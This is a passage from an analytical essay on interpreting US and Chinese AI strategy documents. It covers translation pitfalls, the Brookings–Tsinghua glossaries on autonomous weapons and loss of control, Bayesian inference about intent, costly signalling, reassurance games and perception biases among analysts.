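Leading American officials nevertheless described military-civil fusion as a system already in place. In January 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told an audience in San Francisco that Chinese law required companies and researchers to share technology with the military. If that is so, any Chinese AI company or visiting scientist could be a supplier to the armed forces, and broad restrictions make sense. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported the policy, and officials later cited the policy to justify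 export controls.

Elsa Kania, one of DigiChina's four translators, and Lorand Laskai disputed this picture in a January 2021 CNAS report, *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*. They considered the policy real and concerning, but still largely aspirational, with Chinese officials carrying it out unevenly. On this view, investigating particular companies and laboratories makes more sense than treating them all as part of the military.

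Some evidence supports the opposite view. According to New America, three military organisations had seats in the office that coordinated the 2017 plan, and its advisory committee included specialists in civil-military integration. The armed forces therefore had a say in the programme from the start, but this doesn't show how much civilian technology reached them or that companies had no choice.

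Counting how often the phrase 军民融合 ("military-civil fusion") appears does not reliably show whether the policy has changed. Xi Jinping used the phrase in his report to the Communist Party's congress in 2017 but not in 2022, when he spoke of "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Beijing may have dropped the label because it had become a liability abroad, while keeping much of the policy.

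### Dominance and leadership

American texts are similarly hard to translate into Chinese. Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI has "American Leadership" in its title and "global AI dominance" in its statement of policy. A Chinese translator can render "leadership" as 领先, being ahead, or as 领导, being in charge of others. "Dominance" can be 主导地位, a leading or controlling position, or the harsher 霸权, "hegemony", which is an accusation in Chinese politics. The preamble to China's constitution commits the country to opposing hegemonism.

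These words suggest different policies. If China is merely behind, it can try to catch up, but if the United States wants hegemony, catching up in industry may not be enough. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of how American military AI affects strategic stability, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) write that the United States wants to preserve its military advantage and 霸权地位 ("hegemonic status"). They recommend that China greatly improve its ability to fight with AI, while also seeking global rules and cooperation with Washington. This recommendation can't be blamed on one word, because the phrase is their own description, not a translation of an American text, and their case for a build-up rests mainly on the risk of a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

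"Dominance" is a harsh word in English too, so a hostile reading of it can't be blamed entirely on translators. A Chinese translation that said the United States only wanted to be ahead would be too mild.

American readers have also received a softened translation. The 2017 plan said that the major developed countries were trying to grasp 主导权 in the international competition over technology. The term shares 主导 with the usual Chinese translation of "dominance". DigiChina and FLIA both translated it as "the initiative", which is defensible but hides how close the plan's description of foreign governments was to what Americans would soon write about China.

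### Checking a translation

An analyst with little Chinese can still catch many of these problems by starting with the original. The Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government technology agency, put a notice on the front of its own translation of the 2017 plan, telling readers always to consult the Chinese text before quoting it or relying on it for an important decision. Even someone who needs a dictionary can find every appearance of 主要 and see what it describes.

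The next step is to compare two independent translations and investigate where they differ. In DigiChina's translation, the competitiveness of China's AI industry reaches a "world-leading level" by 2030, but in FLIA's it reaches only the "international advanced level". The Chinese word is 领先, "leading", so FLIA's version is too weak. An article that quotes DigiChina doesn't count as a second translation, and two translations can agree and still lose part of the meaning, as they did with 主导权.

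Checking how the same body has used a term at other times also helps. The State Council's 2030 goals in "AI Plus" do not repeat its earlier phrase about an innovation centre. The older goal may still stand, but an analyst who presents it as Beijing's latest wording is using language that is eight years out of date.

Finally, the analyst should ask a native speaker who knows the subject, and preferably more than one, what officials receiving the document would take the phrase to mean. Specialists can agree on the words and still disagree about that. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* notes that the plan's four translators later published three different views of its significance. One view was that the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". Another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who wrote it.

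If the meaning is still in doubt, the analyst should print the Chinese phrase with both translations and check whether the policy recommendation holds under each.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries

Researchers at the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have tried to explain disputed terms directly to each other. Since 2019 they have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts and former officials talk without negotiating for their governments. Early on, the participants found that they lacked shared definitions. Xiao Qian of CISS said at the Brookings event *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that a glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged them to write their own glossary. The five main nuclear powers had published that nuclear glossary in 2022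 after ten years of difficult discussions about the terms.

The two teams started with terms that appeared on both their lists. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) mentions 25 overlapping entries and a plan for a joint glossary. In February 2024 the teams discussed the first six, which included autonomous weapons systems, lethality and human-machine interaction. By then, according to Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they were comparing their government agencies' published definitions rather than looking for a common one. Each team released its own glossary on 30 August 2024. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records a second round in February 2025, for which the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine. The third round, completed in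 January 2026, added one term, "loss of control".

Some of the differences could cause serious misunderstandings. In Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a Chinese government paper that divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon must have at least five traits:

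- it is lethal;
- no human can intervene at any point in the mission;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it learns and extends its own functions beyond what people can predict.

Under the American definition, a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if an operator can recall it, but such a drone falls outside the Chinese category of unacceptable weapons. If the two governments agreed to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" without resolving this difference, China could keep building these drones in good faith and Americans could accuse it of cheating.

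The teams also differ on "meaningful human control". Under the American definition, it depends on whether operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge that an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. The Chinese team noted that the phrase is not an official military term and took it to mean that a human confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. The Chinese wording is stricter in one way, because it requires human confirmation before the strike no matter how good the design and training are.

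Both teams apply "loss of control" to AI systems that humans can no longer direct or oversee, but Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also lists a case in which extremists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans would normally call that misuse, because the system may be doing what its user asked. Officials who agreed to cooperate on "loss of control" could therefore bring different experts and plans.

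The glossaries did not establish a single English translation of 安全 either. The phrase 安全、可靠、可控 becomes "secure, reliable, manageable" in English in the first Chinese report and "safe, reliable, and controllable" in the third.

China Daily reported that Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese team, told an audience that the point was "understanding why we define things differently". The article called the result a "shared glossary", although each team had written its own.

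No official American or Chinese text is known to have adopted a definition from the glossaries. The American team said that none of its definitions was official and that government policy would supersede them. So far, most of the borrowing has been by the teams, which took definitions from Pentagon directives, Chinese military dictionaries and national standards.

At the Brookings event, Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, traced the Biden-Xi agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to the publication of a "common glossary". The presidents met less than three months after it appeared. But the American glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions, and the Pentagon had promised human control before the glossary came out. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, claimed only that the experts had agreed on the principle in their talks and that the presidents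 later endorsed it.

Official negotiators may eventually need the definitions. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS proposes extending the nuclear principle to other powerful strategic weapons. The two governments would first have to agree on which weapons those are, and Sun suggests that the Track II experts start listing them.

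## Estimating intent from public statements

Once an analyst knows whom a document represents and what its words mean, the harder job is to work out what it reveals about the government behind it. A statement is weak evidence of whether a rival is expansionist or seeking security if both kinds of state would publish it. Many readers consider only the expansionist explanation. An expansionist state would probably write a national plan to "win the AI race", but a security-seeking state might write one too, to please voters or to get money for its laboratories.

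### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a text should move the estimate. It is simplest in odds. A reader who puts the chance that a rival is expansionist at 40 per cent, and the chance that it is a security seeker at 60 per cent, has odds of 40 to 60, or two to three. Then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{expansionist})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{security seeker})}$$

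The likelihood ratio is the probability that an expansionist state would make the statement, divided by the probability that a security seeker would. A ratio of one leaves the estimate of intent unchanged.

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) explained Bayes' theorem to its analysts in *Theorem for Prediction*. In *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* it considered using the theorem for strategic warning, where analysts weigh the hypothesis that an attack is imminent against the hypothesis that it is not. One proposed test was to apply the theorem to past crises, using the evidence analysts had before they knew the outcome.

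The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real country. Two readers start by putting the chance that a rival is expansionist at 40 per cent, and both think that 90 per cent of expansionist states would publish a plan to win the race. They disagree only about how many security seekers would publish such a plan to please voters. One thinks 70 per cent would, and the other thinks 20 per cent would.

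| Share of security seekers that would publish | Start | After one plan | After a second, independent plan | If no plan had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 46% | 52% | 18% |
| 20% | 40% | 75% | 93% | 8% |

For the first reader, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which raises the odds from 0.67 to 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent. For the second, it is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the odds to 3, a probability of 75 per cent. After two plans, the first reader puts the probability near 50 per cent and the second is nearly certain, although they have read the same documents and agree about how expansionists behave.

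The estimate that deserves the most work is therefore the share of security seekers that would say the same thing, which depends largely on the rival's domestic politics. One way to estimate this share is to look at governments that nobody suspects of expansionism. Britain's 2021 AI strategy was a plan to make the country a "global AI superpower", and South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers. If states like these use superlatives, superlatives from Beijing or Washington are only weak evidence of expansionist intent. The comparison is imperfect because a great power, unlike a middle power, knows that its boasts will frighten other governments.

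An analyst's conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. With the weaker ratio of 1.3, an analyst who began at 10 per cent moves to about 13 per cent, and one who began at 80 per cent moves to 84 per cent. The two still disagree about as much as before, though both have read the plan correctly.

### When a second plan adds nothing

The 52 and 93 per cent in the table were calculated on the assumption that the second plan is independent of the first. Suppose instead that the reader's own government published a plan to win the race between the two. A security seeker that would otherwise have kept quiet now has a reason to publish a second plan. If 90 per cent of both security seekers and expansionists would reply with a similar plan, the likelihood ratio for the reply is one, and the second reader should stay at 75 per cent. If he uses the old ratio of 4.5 again, he arrives at 93 per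 cent, and the whole increase comes from his own government's behaviour.

The mistake can repeat itself. A reader at 93 per cent has a stronger case for a tougher plan at home, which provokes another reply, which he again counts as fresh evidence. That is a spiral, and each step in it looks like careful attention to what the rival has published. (Establishing that one plan really did provoke another is a separate and difficult problem.)

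Analysts can overestimate a government's ambition by counting copies of a national policy as independent evidence. An analyst who treats 20 provincial programmes under "AI Plus" as 20 signs of national ambition is counting one sign 20 times. The programmes also provide some evidence that provincial officials follow instructions.

The 70 and the 20 per cent are both judgements, because there are too few great powers to measure how often security seekers publish aggressive AI plans. CIA analysts who tried the method on political questions admitted to "certain reservations" in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, and found their Middle East study, the most complex of the three, less satisfying than the other two. Dual use is another difficulty, particularly with general-purpose AI models, which *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) describes as cheap to convert to military purposes. Many announcements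 about such models therefore have a likelihood ratio close to one. The main benefit of the arithmetic is probably that two analysts have to find out which number they disagree about.

### When cheap talk informs

Much of a national AI plan is cheap talk, meaning statements a government can make just as easily whether or not they are true. For example, a security-seeking state would sincerely promise to develop AI for the good of humanity, but an expansionist state would make the same promise to avoid alarming anyone.

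People nevertheless give some credit to cheap talk, meaning statements that cost the speaker nothing. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) told American adults about a country that threatened war over territory. Among those who read that the threat had cost the country nothing, 54 per cent still found it credible. This shows that cheap talk can persuade people, but not whether they are right to believe it.

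A public statement can be evidence of intent if it risks provoking rivals. Trager points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat changes how other states see the speaker. They may arm or look for allies, so a government that knows this and threatens anyway is more likely to mean it. By this logic, open talk of AI dominance is some evidence of intent, because it gives rivals a reason to speed up. It is weaker evidence if the government gains enough approval at home to make up for the damage abroad.

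Words alone can also be informative when the speaker gives something up by saying them. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes how the United States made its commitment to Berlin more believable in the 1960s by acknowledging that it would back down over Czechoslovakia. If a Chinese negotiator said that access to chipmaking equipment mattered far more than rules on investment, the remark would likewise be believable because it would weaken China's bargaining position on investment.

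In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They regard private diplomatic assurances as a standard case of cheap talk, but think officials can give rivals some evidence of their aims by stressing them consistently over a long period. McManus found in *Statements of Resolve* that threats influence adversaries more when the state making them has the military and political capacity to carry them out.

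Old crises show most clearly how officials weigh words, because the files are open. Katagiri and Min (2019) used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to compare Soviet statements with the White House's assessments. Actions shaped American perceptions more than any kind of message did, and private messages were more precise than public ones. Their explanation, in *Public and Private Signals*, is that public statements have to compete with a lot of noise before anyone notices or believes them. A published AI strategy is also a public statement, but officials may have months to study it, rather than the days they have to react in a nuclear crisis, so they can filter out more of the noise.

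### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is a statement or act that brings the sender a loss, either immediately or if the sender breaks its promise. In Bayesian terms, the loss is useful if it makes a dishonest sender less likely than an honest one to send the signal. If both would willingly accept the loss, the likelihood ratio is one, however large the loss.

Quek sorted costly signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and by whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. These two distinctions give four mechanisms. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

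Quek also tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Each read about the same territorial threat, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out. The last column gives the average ratings.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example from CSET | Rating at cost 0, 2 and 10 |
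|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids the cost | Public commitment to test AI models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investment in test facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing checks on the use of AI chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Recovers the cost | Investment in more interpretable models | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

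For three of the mechanisms, a small cost made threats no more credible than no cost at all. Credibility ratings fell slightly, but the drops were not statistically significant. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both cost levels. Quek's results fit an older suspicion that a half-hearted gesture shows a lack of resolve. Quek tested threats between imaginary countries, so the numbers can't be applied directly to promises about AI. Still, a government that hopes to reassure a rival with a low-cost gesture should not expect much.

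A government ties its hands when going back on its word would bring embarrassment or punishment. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, seems to do this by publicly committing the department to a review process, but the constraint is loose. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a new working group, yet imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement for a human "in the loop" that the directive doesn't contain. A rival that believed them could wrongly conclude that the United States had broken a promise. Breaking a real promise may also go unpunished, since Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would object if their leaders broke a promise to an adversary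 and the country gained from it.

Sunk costs have a different weakness, which is that states with different aims can have reason to make the same investment. A state that wants safe systems and a state that wants reliable weapons for an attack would both build an expensive test range for military AI. Patell and Guest take the argument further for a country that expects AI to give it overwhelming power. They argue that an expansionist country in that position has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm than a restrained one does, so it will spend whatever a restrained country would spend.

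It is uncertain whether a sender will keep bearing installment costs, such as years of inspections or chip accounting. Quek notes that some signals of this type therefore need support from a second mechanism, such as a public commitment. Patell and Guest's objection also applies to these signals, because an expansionist state can accept the burden to gain time.

Reducible costs, which a government takes on up front but can offset by doing what it said, come closest to rewarding honesty. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive today but make a war less damaging if it carries out its threat. A promise of restraint has to reward a government for holding back instead. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, lose them if it used AI to threaten another country's survival, and get them back if it did not. They concede that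 nobody has much experience with such an arrangement and that the deposit might have to be enormous, because the gains from cheating could be enormous.

CSET's cautions mostly concern who sends a signal and who else receives it. Companies lead much of the work on AI, and they may see costs quite differently from governments. Anthropic held back its Claude model until a competitor had released a similar one, which CSET treated as a costly signal of caution. But the signal came from a company, and a foreign reader might take it for a state's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

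Governments can also send costly signals by accident. When American officials promote "democratic AI", with commitments to privacy and civil liberties, they risk a breach with partners who don't share those values, and charges of hypocrisy if the United States falls short. The openness that makes a signal convincing can also conflict with security, because a government may have to reveal how a system works to prove that it has limits. CSET warns that signals sent together can contradict one another. The Japanese Institute of Geoeconomics, in *Takaichi's Strengths and the Need for 'Strategic Signaling'*, describes a combination that is common in AI policy, in which capabilities grow while the language stays ambiguous, and readers assume the worst.

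Signals of intent can also expire. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarises a December 2023 article in which Owen Daniels of CSET used President Biden's executive order on AI to argue for clear signals of intent. The order did not outlast Biden's presidency, so a rival who had correctly read it as sincere would still have been wrong to rely on it.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

If words are cheap and many costs can be faked, two security seekers might never find each other. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that they can, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of the model that runs as follows:

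1. Each government knows its own type and puts a probability *t*, its trust, on the other being a security seeker.
2. Both decide at the same moment whether to cooperate on a preliminary matter. Its importance relative to the main matter is α, so α = 0.5 means half as important.
3. Each sees what the other did and revises its trust.
4. Both decide whether to cooperate on the main matter.

A security seeker ranks the outcomes as in Jervis's Stag Hunt, and an expansionist state ranks them differently:

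| Outcome | Security seeker | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Being exploited hurts both types of state equally, but only the expansionist state would rather exploit a partner than work with one, so it gives up more by cooperating.

Consider what it can do in the preliminary round. If it grabs what it can, it expects to gain 2α*t*, and then everyone knows what it is. If it pretends to be peaceful, it expects α(2*t* − 1) now and 2*t* later, when it betrays a partner that has come to trust it. Pretending stops paying once α exceeds 2*t*. A security seeker makes its own calculation. By cooperating it expects α(3*t* − 1) now and 2*t* later, against α*t* if it refuses. When trust is below one half, cooperation separates the two types if

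$$2t < \alpha < \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

With trust at one third, for a gesture to reveal intent, the preliminary matter must be between two thirds and twice as important as the main one. If it matters less, expansionists may cooperate too, and the gesture proves little. If it matters more, even security seekers are too frightened to try. A joint statement on the benefits of AI would matter too little, and opening a weapons laboratory to inspectors might well matter too much.

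Kydd concluded that a suitable range exists however little the two sides trust each other. The formula supports this, but the range can become very narrow. With trust at one in ten, it runs from 0.20 to 0.25. Governments can't measure the importance of an AI agreement that precisely, so deeply distrustful rivals could easily choose the wrong first step.

### The laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. The computer paired the players at random, made each a security seeker or an expansionist, and told them the probability that their partner was a security seeker: one third, one half or two thirds. The importance of the preliminary round varied from 0.2 to 2 times that of the main round, where a player could earn up to a dollar. Between the rounds, players guessed their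 partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

The results were in the direction Kydd had predicted. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the preliminary stakes were intermediate. Cooperative moves were also better evidence that a player was a security seeker when the stakes were higher. Security seekers made fewer than 60 per cent of these moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. If the two types were about equally common overall, as the design implies, the likelihood ratio of a cooperative move in favour of a security seeker rose from under 1.5 to more than 5.

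In theory, pairs of security seekers should have cooperated every time in the main round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. In practice, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent for all levels of trust combined, and at 54 per cent with high trust. With low trust, cooperation failed 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes, so initial distrust reduced cooperation more than Kydd's conclusion suggests.

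Part of the reason was pessimism. In conditions where a rational security seeker should have cooperated in the first round, players refused 43.4 per cent of the time. Refusing cost them money. With high trust and preliminary stakes of 0.6, cooperating was worth 91 cents on average and refusing 65 cents. Players who refused also judged their partners correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Why some people assume the worst is a question of psychological bias.

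Experienced officials may reason better than students, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge. But the students knew the true odds that a partner was a security seeker and exactly what each choice was worth, and nobody could disguise a refusal as cooperation. No foreign ministry has these advantages, so reassurance between real rivals is probably no easier than it was for the students.

### Why reassurance is harder than threat

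Much of the theory of costly signals came from the study of threats, and it doesn't fully apply to reassurance. A government that means a threat often loses little by making it credible. Extra weapons cost money, but they also help if it has to fight, and a public vow to stand firm does it no harm if it does stand firm. Yoder argues that the usual ways of reassuring a rival are different because they hurt honest senders too. A security seeker that cuts its forces is more exposed to that rival and to everyone else. It may therefore send only weak signals, which an expansionist state can imitate with little sacrifice.

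A rising state's good behaviour while it is weak is also little evidence of peaceful aims, because an expansionist state does best to hide its aims until it is stronger. Yoder applies this to China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but American observers knew that an expansionist China would also have cooperated, to keep its economy growing and avoid containment. So China had few ways to prove that its aims were peaceful, even if they were.

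The same argument applies to the United States if it pulls far ahead in AI. Patell and Guest give two reasons a rival might discount American promises of restraint. More power could remove the constraints that make restraint sensible today, and new leaders, or the same leaders with more power, could want different things. In either case, the rival could believe that American promises are sincere now and still be afraid.

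It can also be unclear which of a state's aims a reassuring act reflects. Yoder lists at least four motives that could explain China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, military position, control of trade and national identity. Some would worry Washington much more than others, and China has reason to stress the harmless ones whatever its real motives are. Likewise, Chinese cooperation on AI accidents might show only that China fears accidents, and an American analyst would be wrong to take it as a sign of moderate aims towards Taiwan.

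Domestic decisions can sometimes signal a government's intent without making it vulnerable. Between 1985 and 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and relaxed emigration rules for Soviet Jews, and Western governments came to trust him more. These were large steps for a Soviet leader, but they gave the West no military opening. A government's rules for its own use of AI could work similarly if they reveal something about what it wants abroad. That link is far from certain, since a state can restrain its police and still want to dominate its neighbours.

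A government's own policy also affects how much it can learn about a rival's intent. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* develops a model in which a government that rewards every friendly act gets more cooperation, but much of it comes from hostile states that want the reward. If the government rewards less, the remaining friendly acts are better evidence of intent, but it loses some short-term cooperation that would have been useful whatever the motive. Yoder mentions that applying limited containment however the rival behaves would give an expansionist state less to gain from acting friendly. But a security-seeking state would face the same containment and might take it as proof of hostility.

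## Correcting for bias in the reader

Many of the students in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory assumed the worst of their partners even when it cost them money. An analyst reading a rival's AI strategy is also influenced by beliefs formed over a career and by colleagues' opinions. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes the errors that tend to result, three of which are especially troublesome when the evidence is a published text.

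### Three biases from Jervis

People fit new evidence to what they already believe. Jervis did not think this was always irrational, since most evidence about a rival is ambiguous and a belief that has worked well deserves some weight. This habit becomes a problem when no evidence could count against the belief. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who would hardly have been reassured by an increase, replied that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

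China's Global AI Governance Action Plan calls on "all parties" to develop and govern AI together. A reader who thinks China is expansionist sees an attempt to write everyone's rules, while one who thinks China is a security seeker sees an offer to share. Both become more confident in what they already believed. Under Bayes' rule, their prior beliefs should set the starting odds, but they mistakenly let those beliefs set the likelihood ratio too. One check is to imagine that the plan had not mentioned foreign governments. If the suspicious reader would then have accused China of acting alone, the actual wording should not have made that reader more suspicious.

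People also see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is, because outsiders see what a foreign government does but not the quarrels and confusion behind it. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) cites the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during a NATO operation in 1999. American officials blamed outdated maps, but China's leaders and public found an accident implausible.

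A Chinese reader could mistakenly take President Trump's comparison of the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project as proof that Washington was carrying out the congressional commission's AGI proposal. American readers can make the same mistake by treating a Chinese company's army contract as a step in the 2017 plan, when the company may just have wanted the money.

The third error, which Acheson made about the NATO treaty, is to assume that one's own peaceful aims are obvious. In an example Abbe takes from Jervis, American officials during a 1967 truce saw North Vietnamese forces in the south as proof of continued aggression, while the United States was also sending in more troops and supplies. They did not consider that the North Vietnamese could draw the same conclusion about them.

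A reader could easily make this error with the 2017 plan, which says that developed countries were trying to seize 主导权 (the initiative, or dominance) in technology. The remark may express fear, but an American official who is sure that the United States wants only to be safe will probably read it as propaganda or an excuse for aggression.

### What leaders and agencies look at

Biases also differ by job. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British governments judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied heavily on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings, and on whatever their own theories led them to look for. Intelligence agencies relied mostly on the rival's military capabilities, which they were organised to count. Reagan came to trust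 Gorbachev partly through meeting him, while American intelligence agencies continued to stress Soviet weapons.

The two groups can agree on what the Biden-Xi agreement on human control of nuclear weapons says and still disagree about China. A president who was in the room may remember how sincere the other leader seemed, while an agency that tracks warheads and chips may give the agreement almost no weight.

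A long national AI plan is less vivid than a summit and harder to count than missiles, so it fits neither habit well. Both groups may therefore use it mainly to illustrate conclusions they reached in other ways. Yarhi-Milo's few cases are all British or American, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders notice.

### Trying to see the rival's point of view

An obvious remedy is to imagine how things look from the other side. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), using 2016 data from members of the public in China and the United States. Respondents read about military confrontations set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. In both countries, they thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed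 Chinese intentions.

Some respondents first had to consider how the other side saw the situation. Among Americans, this increased support for answering a conciliatory move with another. Among Chinese respondents, it reduced that support and increased willingness to escalate, because they tended to see the American concession as weakness. Someone who already thinks a rival is predatory may imagine the rival's thoughts vividly but still assume predatory motives.

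The data are old, and attitudes have changed. Abbe suggests that Americans today might react more like the Chinese respondents, since the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. But nobody has shown this, and by 2026 American opinion had softened a little, with 27 per cent viewing China favourably, up from 14 per cent in 2023.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that theorists expect to calm a security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear deterrence, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But a short prompt is a weak treatment, and an official who works on China for years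 has much more exposure to all four.

Results are more encouraging for international treaties, a less hostile subject. Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, surveyed 6,292 people in the United States in three waves. They described a treaty with China or India on climate change or nuclear weapons, and asked a random group to consider the foreign leader's perspective before giving their own opinion. This raised support for cooperation modestly, and only among people with weak party loyalties, whichever treaty or country they read about. Officials whose party has made toughness on China part of its identity may be as unresponsive as strong partisans, although the study did not test officials.

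These experiments measured what people wanted to do after trying to see another point of view, not whether they saw it correctly. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) tested accuracy in a survey of 839 people in the United States. Half of them rated the kinds of harm they feared from climate change or illegal immigration, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half guessed the ratings of people worried about the issue. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people plausibly gave, and compared the results with random guessing.

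On average the guessers beat chance, but only because of those who thought the issue was dangerous themselves. The others did no better than chance, although their wrong answers were closer to the right ones than random answers would have been, which suggests that they were trying. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help. Everyone involved was in one country, nobody was lying, and the guessers could have met the people they were guessing about.

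The result suggests that an American analyst who sees nothing threatening in American AI policy will struggle to say what a Chinese official finds threatening about it, however hard the analyst tries. A colleague who also finds the policy alarming may guess better. Interviewing Chinese specialists or reading what they write for one another should work better still.

### How power can increase fear

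Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling powerful makes people rely more on instinct and see more threats. If so, the leading country in AI would be the less calm reader, even though it has less to fear.

Pomeroy tested this in July 2021 on 880 adults in Beijing. They imagined leading a country whose neighbour was about to build a nuclear bomb, with a 10 per cent chance that it would eventually use nuclear weapons against them. Some learned that their country was much more powerful and that an attack had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the nuclear programme. The rest learned that the two countries were about equal and that an attack had a 10 per cent chance. On a scale from 0 to 10, the powerful group rated the threat a quarter of a point higher, although the stated danger was the same. The effect was larger among people who had said beforehand that other countries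 often have aggressive intentions towards China.

A similar experiment in May 2024 with 1,434 adults in the United States added a group that led a weak country. The powerful group rated the neighbour's intentions 0.24 points more aggressive on a seven-point scale than the weak group did. Its support for an attack was also 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale.

The increase in perceived threat is small, and Pomeroy's explanation for it is less secure than the finding. In these stories, greater power came with a better chance of a successful attack. That is a good reason to favour attacking, and people who favour an attack may then exaggerate the threat to justify it. One of Pomeroy's measures of instinctive thinking was agreement that it would be better to take risky military action now than to face losses later, but a careful thinker might also agree if the chance of success were 90 per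 cent. Earlier experiments on power and fear also had conflicting results, and in one of them the stronger side felt less threatened.

Pomeroy's evidence from real decision-makers is suggestive too. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO expansion and Ukraine as threats. This held after Pomeroy controlled for ruling-party membership and military service. But someone who accepts official claims about Russia's strength may also accept official warnings about its enemies. Pomeroy also found that, in 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, words for foreign threats were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness.

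If Pomeroy is right, an AI strategy that promises dominance could make its own authors more afraid. An American analyst who reads a Chinese plan soon after an American breakthrough should not assume that the success has made them a calmer reader.

### How audiences receive reassurance

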